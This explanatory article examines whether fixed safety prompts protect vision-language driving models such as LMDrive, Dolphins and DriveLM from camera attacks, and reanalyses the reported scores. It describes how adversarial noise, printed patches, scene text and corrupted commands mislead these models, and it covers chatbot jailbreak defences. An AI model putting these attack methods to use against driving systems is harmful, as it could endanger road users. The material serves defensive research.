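# Safety instructions in the prompt as a defence for vision-language driving models

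## What does a driving model read, and how can it be attacked?

A vision-language driving model is a neural network that takes camera images and text and returns an answer about the road, a planned path or commands for the vehicle. Researchers often call the versions that return a path or commands vision-language-action models, but "driving model" here covers both kinds. The design is attractive because its language model has learned from large amounts of general text and can apply some of that knowledge to situations that are rare in recorded driving. It can also explain its reasons in words.

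Vision-language driving models are easy to mislead through the camera. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* that small computed changes to the image make a model's answers worse and can send a simulated car off its route and into a fence. One simple defence is a safety prompt, which is fixed text added to the model's input to make its decisions safer. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Wang and colleagues wrote two such prompts. Text-Scene adds safety constraints, such as avoiding collision risks, and Text-Chain asks for consistency between perception, prediction and planning. Both brought small gains on two models and a larger gain on a third. How much a safety prompt can do depends on where the prompt and the attack each enter the model.

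### From camera frame to steering command

Suppose a car approaches a junction with the instruction to turn left. The model processes the picture and the sentence separately at first and then together, which Wang and colleagues write, in slightly different notation, as

o = f_l( f_v(image), f_t(text) )

Here f_v is the vision encoder, a network that turns one or more camera frames into visual tokens, lists of numbers that represent what is in the picture. The tokenizer, f_t, splits the sentence into words and pieces of words and gives each a numerical code. The language model, f_l, takes in both and produces output tokens, o. The last step, y = f_p(o), depends on the task. If the task is to answer a question, f_p decodes the tokens into text. For driving, a small adapter network converts them into waypoints, the points the car should pass through next, and a controller works out the throttle,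 brake and steering angle needed to reach them.

An image attack replaces the image with image + δ, where δ is the attacker's change. A safety prompt s replaces the text with s + text. A defended model under attack therefore computes

o = f_l( f_v(image + δ), f_t(s + text) )

In the formula, the safety instruction s is not an input to the encoder f_v, so it cannot change what the encoder extracts from the image. If the encoder's output contains no trace of a pedestrian, the instruction cannot restore it. The instruction can only change how f_l interprets the tokens it receives, and only if f_l gives weight to instructions, which driving models do unevenly. Among other defences, an image-side defence filters, repairs or rejects the image before it reaches f_v, and an output limit checks or changes the decision before the vehicle acts.

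### Three older models and their successors

The direct evidence on safety prompts comes from three research models built in 2023 and 2024. One of them, Dolphins (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023), is a conversational driving assistant built on OpenFlamingo, an open general-purpose vision-language model. It takes a video clip, an instruction and the car's past control signals as input, and answers in words.

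*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) splits a driving decision into linked questions, first about perception (what is there), then prediction (what it may do) and planning (which actions would be safe), and ends with a speed and steering category and a set of waypoints. Its own baseline uses the BLIP-2 model, but Wang and colleagues describe the DriveLM model they attacked as based on LLaMA, Meta's language model, so the two sets of results are not for quite the same system.

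Of the three models, only LMDrive drove in the simulator during the attack experiments. Shao, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LMDrive*, connected a language model to four cameras and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, and let it drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The LiDAR matters when interpreting the attack results because Wang and colleagues altered only the camera images. LMDrive therefore still had a source of unaltered information about obstacles, which Dolphins and DriveLM lacked.

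The more recent *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, returns a written chain of reasons and a path of 64 waypoints covering about six seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* lists SimLingo, OpenDriveVLA, AutoVLA, EMMA and ReCogDrive among the other model families of its generation. In August 2026 NVIDIA released a much larger successor with a 32-billion-parameter backbone (*Alpamayo2 Super*, 2026). The onboard version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters and goes from pixels to path in 160 to 190 milliseconds on a vehicle computer, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). Dolphins took 1.34 seconds on average on a data-centre processor. At 50 km/h a car travels nearly 19 metres in that time, compared with less than 3 metres in the time Alpamayo 2 Edge takes.

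NVIDIA also trained Alpamayo 2 Edge by trial and error in simulation, while the developers of the three older models relied on recorded examples. A result on Dolphins is weak evidence about Alpamayo because the two models differ in their encoder, training and form of output.

### Where the text comes from

A driving model's prompt includes several kinds of text, and the manufacturer controls some of them much better than others.

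| Text | Example | Can a manufacturer fix it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing prompt | The task definition at the head of a Dolphins prompt | Yes, word for word |
| Question or task | A DriveLM question about a nearby pedestrian | Yes, if the software works through a set list; no, if a passenger asks |
| Earlier answers | DriveLM's answers on perception, added to the planning question | No, the model produces them on the road |
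| Navigation command | "Turn left at the next T-junction" in LMDrive | The phrasing, but not the direction or distance |
| Notice | A warning to LMDrive about pedestrians ahead | The phrasing, but someone must first spot the hazard |

A safety prompt fits most naturally in the first row of the table. LMDrive has no input of that kind, only navigation commands and optional notices, so a fixed safety sentence has to be attached to one of them. In *Alpamayo-R1*, all text is optional. The basic input is video from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and a developer may add user commands and navigation guidance.

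Notices are the closest thing to a safety prompt that a developer has trained a model to use. When Shao and colleagues gave LMDrive notices as hazards arose, collisions with other vehicles fell from 0.33 to 0.17 per kilometre in one version of the model. This shows that text can improve driving, but a notice has an advantage over a safety prompt because it tells the model something new and true about the scene ahead, while a standing instruction to avoid collisions stays the same whatever the scene. Shao and colleagues removed the notices from 75 per cent of the training clips because they feared the model would otherwise drive too cautiously.

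In DriveLM, Sima and colleagues add the model's earlier answers to later questions after the word "Context:", which creates a different problem. If an altered image produces a wrong answer about a traffic light, that answer becomes part of the text for the planning question. An attacker who changes only the image can therefore corrupt the text too.

### Kinds of attack

*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), treats the vision encoder as the main entry point for altered images. The language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into what the model reads. Four kinds of attack matter for safety prompts.

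An image noise attack makes small changes across the whole camera image. The attacker computes these changes to mislead the model and keeps each one within a limit, ε. Wang and colleagues set ε at 0.1, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 lets each colour value change by up to about 25 steps out of 255. This is a large limit, and a person might notice the noise on a plain surface such as a clear sky. The attacker can add the noise only with a device on the camera or access to the software that handles its images.

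Their method also explains why they wrote two safety prompts. One part of the attack starts from a planning mistake and has GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, work backwards to a false account of the scene that would lead to it. The attack then adjusts the pixels until CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a sentence match, rates the image as close to that account. Text-Chain is the answer to this part. Another part pushes CLIP's judgement of the scene from "safe" to "unsafe" or the reverse, and Text-Scene is meant to counter that. (A third simply drives the altered image away from the original in CLIP's internal representation, and has no prompt of its own.)

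A patch attack puts a visible printed pattern on an object or sign, so the attacker never has to touch the car. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed one patch on the advertising panel of a simulated bus shelter beside a crosswalk and another on a highway billboard. Ten metres from the crosswalk, the bus shelter patch filled only 5 to 7 per cent of the width of the camera image. Across both scenes, Dolphins and two other driving models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames. Without a patch, 3.8 to 6.3 per cent of recommendations were inappropriate. Wang and colleagues tested printed patches against two small robot vehicles that took their high-level commands from Dolphins. In this small test on an indoor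 track, the vehicles completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there was no patch and 2 of 18 when there was one.

A scene-text attack places readable words in the scene, for instance on a roadside board, that the model may take as an instruction. The words enter as pixels through f_v, but their effect depends on f_l treating them as a command. In a corrupted-text attack, the attacker changes the text input itself. Shao and colleagues included a mild, non-malicious form of this in their tests. About 5 per cent of the time, LMDrive received a misleading command for a second or two, such as a lane change on a single-lane road, and had to reject it and drive on safely. A safety prompt gives little protection against an attacker who can rewrite the text at will, because that attacker can also delete the prompt.

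### What the attacker knows

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate directly which pixel changes will alter its output. Black-box attackers lack the weights, and their access to the model varies widely. In the bus-shelter tests, Fernandez and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send images to a model and read its replies, and they used about 6,000 such queries to make one patch. Wang and colleagues allowed their attacker no queries to the target model. They computed the noise on other models, mainly CLIP, and relied on it also working on the target.

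Some attacks transfer between models better than others. When Wang and colleagues computed noise on DriveLM with PGD, a standard white-box method, and applied it to Dolphins, the Dolphins score fell only from 44.88 to 41.49. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) reports better transfer for patches, with a patch made for one driving model keeping 73 to 91 per cent of its success on another. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on keeping the weights secret for much protection.

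Knowing a model's weights is separate from knowing its prompt, and an attacker could learn the wording of a safety prompt without seeing the weights. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack with it in place.

### What the scores measure

Open-loop tests score answers or paths on recorded data, so the model's outputs don't affect the next frame. In closed-loop tests the model drives, and its actions change what it sees next. Small steering errors can therefore build up, though one wrong response may do no harm if the next ones are right. Apart from the runs with robot vehicles, Wang and colleagues tested Dolphins and DriveLM open-loop and LMDrive closed-loop.

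The Dolphins final score averages results on six kinds of question: weather, traffic, time of day, scene, objects and detailed description. Answers are graded on accuracy, similarity of wording and a GPT model's judgement. The average can hide large changes in individual categories. Under FGSM, a simple noise attack, the weather score rose from 51.14 to 71.59 and the traffic score fell from 54.91 to 48.34, but the final score barely changed, from 44.88 without the attack to 44.54. The loss on traffic would matter far more to a driver than the gain on weather.

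DriveLM's final score, 53.55 without an attack, is the average of five answer-grading measures, one of which Wang and colleagues added. Its accuracy component barely varied, at either 70.00 or 71.43 under every attack they tried. Their final score also leaves out the measures of path error and predicted collisions that Sima and colleagues had defined for the planned route. A change in either score reflects a change in the quality of answers, which may or may not correspond to a change in how a car would drive.

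The CARLA driving score better reflects what a passenger cares about. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation. A car that completes 60 per cent of its route with an infraction score of 0.8 gets 48, while one that stops for good after 20 per cent with no infractions gets 20. A prompt that made a model too timid would therefore lower the score even if it prevented crashes.

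LMDrive's driving score without an attack was 49.29 on routes of 150 to 500 metres. Traffic in the simulator varies from run to run, and Wang and colleagues averaged three runs for each condition. Under some attacks the reported spread was more than 4 points, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two defences could easily be due to chance.

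## Did an instruction to avoid collision risks help under attack?

An instruction to avoid collision risks probably raised the driving score of LMDrive, the only attacked model that drove. LMDrive's score fell from 49.29 to 39.99 when Wang and colleagues added noise to its camera images, then rose to 44.53 when they also gave it Text-Scene, the safety prompt that contains the instruction. Neither safety prompt raised scores by as much as one point on Dolphins and DriveLM, which answered questions about recorded scenes. The experiment was small, and it doesn't show whether the instruction protected LMDrive against the attack or would have raised its score even without the attack.

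### Why there were two prompts

Text-Chain targets the part of the attack that gives the model a false line of reasoning, which Wang and colleagues call decision chain disruption. If a model mistakes a red light for green, it will expect crossing traffic to wait and will plan to drive on. Its prediction and plan are sensible given that mistake, so asking for consistency helps only if the false account of the scene contains a contradiction.

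Text-Scene targets risky scene induction, the part that distorts the model's overall judgement of safety. A model given a safety constraint may be less likely to judge a dangerous scene safe. But the constraint doesn't help when the attack makes an empty road look dangerous, and it could make a needless stop more likely.

Neither prompt tells the model that anyone has altered the image. Both were tested against the complete attack, so the scores can't show whether either prompt worked against the part it was meant to counter. Testing each part separately would have shown this. In those tests, if Text-Chain worked as intended, it should have helped most against the false reasoning and much less against the wrong judgement of safety.

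### The scores

The gains are easier to compare as a recovered share, the part of the lost score that a defence wins back:

recovered share = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

For Text-Scene on LMDrive this is (44.53 − 39.99) / (49.29 − 39.99), which is 4.54 / 9.30, or 49 per cent.

| Model | Clean | Attacked | With Text-Chain | With Text-Scene | Recovered by Text-Chain | Recovered by Text-Scene |
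|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 44.88 | 34.67 | 35.28 | 35.60 | 6% | 9% |
| DriveLM | 53.55 | 46.32 | 46.86 | 46.75 | 7% | 6% |
| LMDrive | 49.29 | 39.99 | 42.00 | 44.53 | 22% | 49% |

Only the LMDrive row reflects a change in driving, so the shares aren't comparable across the rows. The 49 per cent in that row doesn't mean that the prompt prevented half of the extra crashes.

Both prompts raised the score under attack on all three models. If neither prompt had any effect, the undefended score would still be the lowest of a model's three attacked scores about one time in three, and the lowest on all three models about one time in 27. This is some evidence that the prompts have an effect, but little evidence of how large it is or on which model it occurs.

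### Small gains on Dolphins and DriveLM

Over three runs, the attacked scores of Dolphins and DriveLM varied by 0.98 and 0.60 points. The largest gains from a safety prompt were 0.93 and 0.54, so repeating the attack without a defence could have produced differences of that size. Wang and colleagues give no spread for the defended scores. If they used the same altured images with and without the prompts, some of the variation would cancel out and the gains would be more credible. A count of the answers that changed would show whether the prompts helped, but they report only averages for this comparison.

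On Dolphins, the gain of 0.93 points reflects a small net improvement. The test set has 486 questions about video clips, so if the six kinds of question are about equally common, the gain is equivalent to four or five answers changing from entirely wrong to entirely right.

The gains also look small compared with the effect of the noise level. Wang and colleagues tested the undefended models at lower noise limits when they built a public dataset of attacked images. The main experiment used a limit of 0.1. At 0.08, undefended Dolphins scored 35.57, almost exactly its score with Text-Scene at 0.1, and undefended DriveLM scored 46.96, slightly above its score with either prompt at 0.1. The comparison is rough because they used more computation to generate the dataset's noise. Still, on these two models a safety prompt helped about as much as reducing the noise by a fifth, and an attacker could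 probably cancel the benefit by increasing the noise slightly. DriveLM's score even rose by 0.31 points when the limit increased from 0.04 to 0.06, more than half of Text-Chain's gain.

A more basic weakness of the Dolphins test is that none of its six types of question is about what the car should do. An instruction to avoid collision risks has little bearing on a question about whether it is raining, and if it improved the answer, the reason would have little to do with collisions.

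Weather also accounts for much of the score lost to the attack. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a different defence on the same dataset. Without a defence, their weather score fell from 47.75 on clean images to 35.40 at the strongest noise level, while the traffic-light score fell only from 62.20 to 59.03 and the time-of-day score rose from 36.79 to 40.47. A defence could therefore recover a good part of the Dolphins loss without helping the model recognise traffic lights.

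The dataset's 140 traffic-sign images would be a better test of a safety prompt, because they come with questions about what the vehicle should do, and an instruction to avoid collisions could plausibly change the answers. The comparison of defences did not include these questions. Patches a quarter as wide and a quarter as tall as the image lowered the Dolphins score on them from 56.56 to 46.54.

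DriveLM's questions cover planning, but its accuracy component barely moved under any attack, and the full range of that movement is worth only 0.29 points of the final score. If accuracy also stayed in that range with the safety prompts, about half of Text-Chain's 0.54 points must have come from the other measures. In that case, the prompt may have changed how the model phrased its answers more than what it would do.

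### How firm is the LMDrive result?

LMDrive's score under attack varied by 0.85 points over three runs, which is less than either gain (2.01 and 4.54 points). But other LMDrive scores in the same experiments varied by up to 4.8 points, and without a spread for the defended runs, we can't tell which figure applies to them.

The choice of spread for the defended runs makes a large difference. The calculation below treats each reported spread as a standard deviation over three runs. It uses 0.85 for the attacked runs and three different values for the defended ones. The standard error is the typical difference that chance alone would produce between two three-run averages. With so few runs, a gain must be roughly three to four times the standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

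| Spread assumed for the defended runs | Where the figure comes from | Standard error | Text-Chain gain, in standard errors | Text-Scene gain, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | LMDrive under attack, no defence | 0.69 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 1.7 | The best version of LMDrive in the tests by Shao and colleagues | 1.10 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 4.8 | The most variable LMDrive score in the attack experiments | 2.81 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

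Text-Scene's gain is distinguishable from chance under the first two assumptions but not the third. Text-Chain's gain is borderline at best. Even under the middle assumption, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Text-Scene's gain runs from about 1 to 8 points, or from a tenth to nearly nine tenths of the loss. The pessimistic assumption is plausible, because Shao and colleagues also built LMDrive on four other pre-trained language models, and those versions varied by 4.3 to 7.2 points over three runs on routes of the same length.

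The driving score also hides how the car improved. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacked car completed 50 per cent of its routes with an infraction score of 0.80, which gives a driving score of 40. It could reach about 44.5 in several ways:

- It covers the same distance with fewer collisions and violations, and the infraction score rises to 0.89.
- It gets further, completing 55.6 per cent of the route, and drives no more safely than before.
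- It becomes timid, completing only 47 per cent of the route, but commits almost no infractions and scores 0.95 on that measure.

The instruction is meant to reduce collisions, as in the first case, but under this attack it could plausibly also help the car get further. The test ends a run and counts it as failed when the car strays too far from its route, and the noise could send the car off the road. A prompt that happened to keep LMDrive on its route would raise the score even if it made the model no more careful. The comparison of defences gives only the driving score, which isn't enough to tell whether the car had fewer collisions or got further.

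Greater caution can raise the driving score even without an attack. Shao and colleagues trained the standard version of LMDrive with some notices and another version with none, then tested both without notices. The more cautious standard version completed 60.0 per cent of its routes, compared with 67.1 per cent for the other version, but had a higher infraction score (0.84 compared with 0.68). Its driving score was 50.6, compared with 45.2. This gain of 5.4 points on clean images was slightly larger than Text-Scene's gain under attack.

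### Would the prompt have raised the score anyway?

Wang and colleagues did not report how the models performed with a safety prompt on clean images. Of all the missing comparisons, this one matters most. If LMDrive with Text-Scene scored about 49 on clean images, the prompt had no effect in normal driving and made up about half of the damage from the attack. If it scored about 54, the prompt was worth the same 4.5 points with or without an attacker, and the attack did as much damage as before. The protective effect of a prompt is the difference between two gains:

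protection = (gain on attacked images) − (gain on clean images)

Text-Scene could also have lowered the score on clean images. It would then protect the car during an attack but make it drive worse on every ordinary journey. Since attacks are rare, even a small loss on clean images might outweigh the benefit.

Text can improve LMDrive's driving on clean images. In tests by Shao and colleagues, the notices that roughly halved collisions with other vehicles also improved the infraction score from 0.81 to 0.87 and cut red-light violations from 0.92 to 0.50 per kilometre. However, the car got stuck slightly more often, 0.27 times per kilometre compared with 0.22. A sentence that is always in the prompt may well do less than a notice, but Text-Scene could still have affected driving on clean images.

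This comparison also changes the assessment of a defence that Peng and colleagues tested on Dolphins. Their system looks for signs of an altered image and, when it finds noise across the whole frame, adds a computed string of text to the prompt. At the strongest noise level, they report that the final score rose from 40.86 to 41.74, a gain of 0.88, which is close to Text-Scene's gain on the same model. On clean images, however, the score rose by 1.80, from 45.03 to 46.83. The protection is therefore −0.92, because the attack lowered the defended model's score by 5.09 points and the undefended model's by 4.17. The reported gain under attack is also doubtful, because the six task scores they give for the undefended model at this noise level average 41.98. Measured against that average, the defence made the model slightly worse.

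*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) provides suitable test questions for the clean comparison. It extends an earlier benchmark by several of Wang's co-authors and has 465 clips of ordinary simulated roads and 1,131 clips with misleading features, such as cracks, shadows and reflections that resemble or hide lane markings. The clean and altered clips share the same questions, including a category that asks for the right driving action. The illusions are natural rather than created by an attacker, and the paper's text defence is a computed prefix rather than a plain sentence. But testing Text-Scene on the same pairing of clean and altered scenes would show whether it protects a model or simply changes its answers everywhere.

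### Would another sentence have done as well?

Adding a safety prompt changes the length and make-up of the input as well as its meaning. Wang and colleagues do not report testing a neutral sentence of equal length, such as a remark about the colour of the car, to separate these effects.

This could matter for LMDrive, because it learned from short commands, with at most one notice per training clip. When Shao and colleagues merged about 10 per cent of consecutive navigation commands into longer ones, the driving score fell from 36.2 to 34.0 in one version of the model and from 34.0 to 31.9 in another. These drops are within the usual variation between runs, but they are as large as Text-Chain's gain, even though the test changed only how the commands were given and added no safety instruction.

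Testing a neutral remark, such as one about the car's colour, would help show how much of the 4.54-point gain came from the safety content. If the remark raised the attacked score by 4 points, the words "avoid collision risks" would account for almost none of the gain, perhaps because any extra text makes the model rely less on the corrupted image. If the remark lowered the score by 2 points, the safety content would have had to make up that loss too, so its real effect would be larger than 4.54 points.

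On Dolphins and DriveLM, a neutral sentence would also help check the grading, which partly rewards wording similar to the reference answers. A prompt that mentions perception, prediction and planning may lead the model to write longer answers or use different terms, which can change the score even if the model understands the scene no better.

### What if the attacker had known?

Wang and colleagues did not test their prompts against an adaptive attacker, so the recovered shares apply only to an attacker who doesn't expect a safety prompt. (Peng and colleagues call the attack adaptive, but they mean that it is tailored to driving.)

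An attacker who expected such an instruction might exploit it. A model told to avoid collisions will brake or swerve if it detects something in the way, so the attacker could try to make it detect an obstacle on an open road. The more faithfully the model obeyed the prompt, the better the attack would work. Text-Scene's 49 per cent could fall to zero against such an attacker, or it could hold up if the noise proved hard to redesign. The experiment does not show which is more likely.

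### The nearest thing to a repetition

Peng and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment. They used Dolphins and the public dataset of attacked images, and tested the six defences from the original comparison that don't use text, but not Text-Chain or Text-Scene. Their scores for the undefended model are still useful because they should match those of Wang and colleagues.

| Noise limit | Dolphins, Wang and colleagues | Dolphins, Peng and colleagues |
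|---|---|---|
| No noise | 44.88 | 45.03 |
| 0.02 | 40.48 | 45.52 |
| 0.04 | 39.73 | 43.58 |
| 0.06 | 37.76 | 43.56 |
| 0.08 | 35.57 | 40.86 |

The two groups agree on clean images but differ by 3.9 to 5.8 points on attacked ones. In the later tests, the weakest noise did no harm. A different version of the GPT model that grades some of the answers might explain part of the gap, but it would have to affect attacked images much more than clean ones. The gap is at least four times the larger of the two gains from a safety prompt on Dolphins, so a gain of less than a point on this test is too small to rely on.

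Peng and colleagues also tested their own defence on three general vision-language models, InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which are no newer than the driving models. So the evidence for Text-Chain and Text-Scene still comes from one set of experiments on Dolphins, DriveLM and LMDrive. Wang and colleagues left tests on commercial driving systems to future work.

A proper repeat of the LMDrive test would need six conditions: clean and attacked images, each with no added text, with a neutral sentence and with Text-Scene. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a protective effect of 4.5 points would require about 5 runs per condition if the spread in scores is 1.7 points, and about 36 if it is 4.8. The routes average about 300 metres, so even the larger number is feasible in a simulator. Route completion and infractions should be reported separately, because a car can avoid collisions by refusing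 to move.

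## How could a sentence change a driving decision?

A safety prompt could change a driving decision by making the model brake on weaker signs of danger, by drawing its attention to image evidence that survived the attack, or by triggering behaviour it learned from similar sentences in training. Research on chatbots, where safety prompts originated, suggests that these prompts mostly make a model more cautious generally and do little to help it tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. In a car, that extra caution would also cause needless braking on clear roads.

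### Three routes

The simplest way a sentence could change a driving decision is by lowering the model's threshold for braking. Suppose the visual tokens from an attacked image still contain some evidence of a pedestrian, but too little for the model to brake. With a prompt about collision risks, the same evidence might be enough. Because the prompt adds no information about the road, the model should also brake more often at shadows and parked cars, whether or not anyone has attacked the image.

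A prompt could also redirect the model's attention, the calculation that sets how much each token influences the output. The prompt's words are part of this calculation, so mentioning collisions could give more weight to the tokens that represent the road ahead. If the attack left those tokens intact, the model would rate blocked roads as more dangerous and clear roads about the same as before. This would be the best outcome, because it would prevent crashes without causing needless braking.

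Driving models sometimes fail to use information they already contain, even without an attack. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), researchers could detect from a driving model's internal state whether a simulated scene contained a hazard, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the car intruded on the hazard's space in every scene they tested at 8 to 12 metres. Another test used 24 scenes in which a second car stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The two cars made contact in 54 per cent of them. Adding a guidance step prevented all of these contacts, but a sentence in the prompt might not.

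Finally, the sentence could trigger a learned response. Shao and colleagues trained LMDrive partly on clips that paired a hazard notice with the driving that followed. A safety prompt that resembles a notice might therefore make LMDrive slow down regardless of what the camera shows. If so, wording close to the training notices should work better than unfamiliar wording with the same meaning, and a model that never trained on such text should hardly respond. This explanation fits the larger gain on LMDrive, but LMDrive was also the only model whose test involved driving.

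SimLingo, a newer driving model, responded only weakly to descriptions of a driving style. In *PersonaDrive* (2026), its average speed rose by 6.2 per cent when the prompt changed from a conservative style to an aggressive one, and its acceleration followed no clear order across styles. A system that looked up recorded examples of each style changed its speed by 19.8 per cent.

| Route | Effect on a clear road | Effect on a blocked road under attack | How to recognise it |
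|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | More needless braking | Helps if some evidence survives | Braking rises on clean and attacked images alike |
| Redirected attention | Little change | Helps if some evidence survives | The model separates blocked roads from clear ones better |
| Learned response | Slower or more hesitant driving | Helps if slower driving happens to avoid the crash | The effect depends on the exact wording and the training data |

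The routes can also operate together. Testing on clean images would separate redirected attention from the other two, and testing several wordings would then help identify a learned response.

### What no sentence can restore

A safety prompt can't change the visual tokens, which the language model needs to tell a blocked road from a clear one. If an attack makes a blocked road produce exactly the same tokens as a clear one, the language model receives identical input in both cases. The prompt could then make the car stop on both roads or on neither, but no wording could make it stop only on the blocked one.

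Real attacks usually leave some difference between the two. The smaller that difference, the more needless stops the car must make for each crash the prompt prevents.

The camera noise didn't alter LMDrive's laser data, so the tokens may still have contained signs of obstacles. This is another possible reason why Text-Scene helped LMDrive more than it helped Dolphins and DriveLM.

### A worked example

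The numbers in this example are invented. Let p be the model's probability that something is blocking the car's path. A needless stop costs 1 unit and a crash costs R units. Driving on then has an expected cost of pR, and braking has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the stop is needless only if the path is clear. Braking is the cheaper choice when

p > 1 / (1 + R)

With R = 9, the car brakes when p exceeds 0.10. A safety prompt that has the same effect as raising R to 49 lowers the threshold to 0.02. The rule summarises how readily a driving model brakes, though the model doesn't carry out this calculation.

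| Situation | p | Without the prompt (threshold 0.10) | With the prompt (threshold 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked path, no attack | 0.90 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Blocked path, weak attack | 0.05 | Drives on | Brakes |
| Blocked path, strong attack | 0.005 | Drives on | Drives on |
| Clear path, most frames | 0.01 | Drives on | Drives on |
| Clear path, 8 per cent of frames | Between 0.02 and 0.10 | Drives on | Brakes needlessly |

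The prompt prevents the crash under the weak attack and makes no difference under the strong one. It also adds needless braking in 8 per cent of clear frames. If the car made two decisions a second, that would be about ten needless brake commands a minute, probably in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike.

An even more forceful prompt would not solve the problem, because the strong attack has made the model rate the blocked road as safer than an ordinary clear one. To brake at p = 0.005, the model would have to act as if R were greater than 199, and it would then also brake in most clear frames, where p is 0.01.

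Redirected attention would instead change p and leave the threshold at 0.10. If it tripled p on blocked roads only, p on the weakly attacked road would rise from 0.05 to 0.15 and the car would brake, with no extra braking on clear roads. On the strongly attacked road, p would reach only 0.015, and the car would still drive on.

Developers can also set a threshold directly. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, built a hazard detector that uses CLIP to compare each camera frame with descriptions such as "hazard on the road" and "normal driving scene". It raises an alarm when the difference between the scores exceeds a threshold. They chose this threshold using labelled video, about half of it without hazards, so they could weigh missed hazards against false alarms. With a safety prompt, the developer doesn't know in advance which value of R the words correspond to,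 and the value may differ between models.

### Safety prompts began in chatbots

Safety prompts became popular as a defence against jailbreaks, which are messages written to get a chatbot past its trained refusals. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed each user's message between two reminders to be responsible and avoid harmful content. They tested these self-reminders on 580 attacks, each combining one of 58 jailbreaks with one of 10 harmful requests.

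| Model | Successful attacks without reminders | Successful attacks with reminders | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% | 20% |

Vicuna's developers had not emphasised human values in its training. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder works well only if the model has already learned the values it refers to, which would make the reminder's effect a learned response. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the last column, because Vicuna improved by 17 percentage points, slightly more than GPT-4's 15. A model that starts further from refusing would also need a bigger push under the threshold explanation.

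If their suggestion is right, a safety prompt would work only on a driving model whose training links words about safety to careful driving. Otherwise the prompt would have no learned behaviour to trigger.

### What happens inside the model

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested whether safety prompts help a model recognise harmful requests, or whether the model already recognises them and the prompts make it more likely to refuse. These two explanations closely match the attention and threshold routes.

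Researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a verb, such as how to capture a person and how to capture precious moments with a camera. For eight chatbots with about 7 billion parameters each, they recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, which is the list of numbers the model uses to predict the first word of its answer. They reduced these lists to two dimensions and compared the positions of the questions with and without three safety prompts.

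The prompts moved both harmful and harmless questions in a direction that made refusal more likely. They did not noticeably widen the gap between the two groups, which were already largely separate without a prompt. Averaged over the eight models, the official Llama 2 safety prompt reduced the share of harmful questions answered from 37 to 5 per cent and raised the share of harmless questions refused from 1 to 8 per cent.

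That is a good trade-off for a chatbot. It was possible because harmful and harmless questions were far apart to begin with, so a shift towards refusal could catch most of the harmful ones before it affected many of the others. An attack on a driving model is meant to close the corresponding gap between dangerous and safe roads, so the same shift would prevent fewer crashes for each needless stop.

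Later work found a similar pattern in a model that also takes images. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely LLaVA-1.5 was to refuse harmful and benign requests under different defences. Safety reminders made the model more likely to refuse both kinds, but did not necessarily increase the difference between them. On one set of test questions, a reminder to be responsible raised the share of harmful requests that the larger version of the model successfully defended against from 30 to 47 per cent, and lowered the share of benign requests it responded to from 96 to 92 per cent.

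Rewriting the request, for example by replacing the image with a caption or adding a caption alongside it, widened the difference in refusal probabilities. In driving, however, a caption made from an attacked image could repeat the attacker's false description of the scene.

Self-reminders, however, gave little protection against image noise in the most relevant chatbot study, *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on two vision-language models against several attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate of an image noise attack fell only from 86.6 to 85.2 per cent, while that of an attack through added text fell from 94 to 51 per cent. On Qwen2-VL, the rate fell from 97.4 to 95.4 per cent for the image noise attack and from 79 to 29 per cent for the text attack.

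The image noise in these tests was designed to make the model comply with a harmful request, which it could do without hiding the request. The reminder may therefore have failed even when the model still had the information it needed to refuse. Noise can apparently push a model towards a particular response too strongly for a sentence in the prompt to reverse it. If the same happens in driving, a safety prompt could fail even when the visual tokens still show the pedestrian.

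### Refusing a request and judging a road

The chatbot studies apply only partly to driving, because refusing a harmful request is easier than judging whether a road is safe. An ordinary jailbreak prompt still contains the harmful request, however well the attacker disguises it, whereas a driving model has to find the evidence of danger in an image that the attacker has altered.

A chatbot can also refuse at any time without putting anyone at immediate physical risk, but a car has no equally safe response. Greer and colleagues warn that giving too much weight to words such as "stop" or "wait" can increase the risk of rear-end collisions, deadlock and freezing. The right response may be to slow down, change lanes or continue through a junction, and the car has to choose again a moment later.

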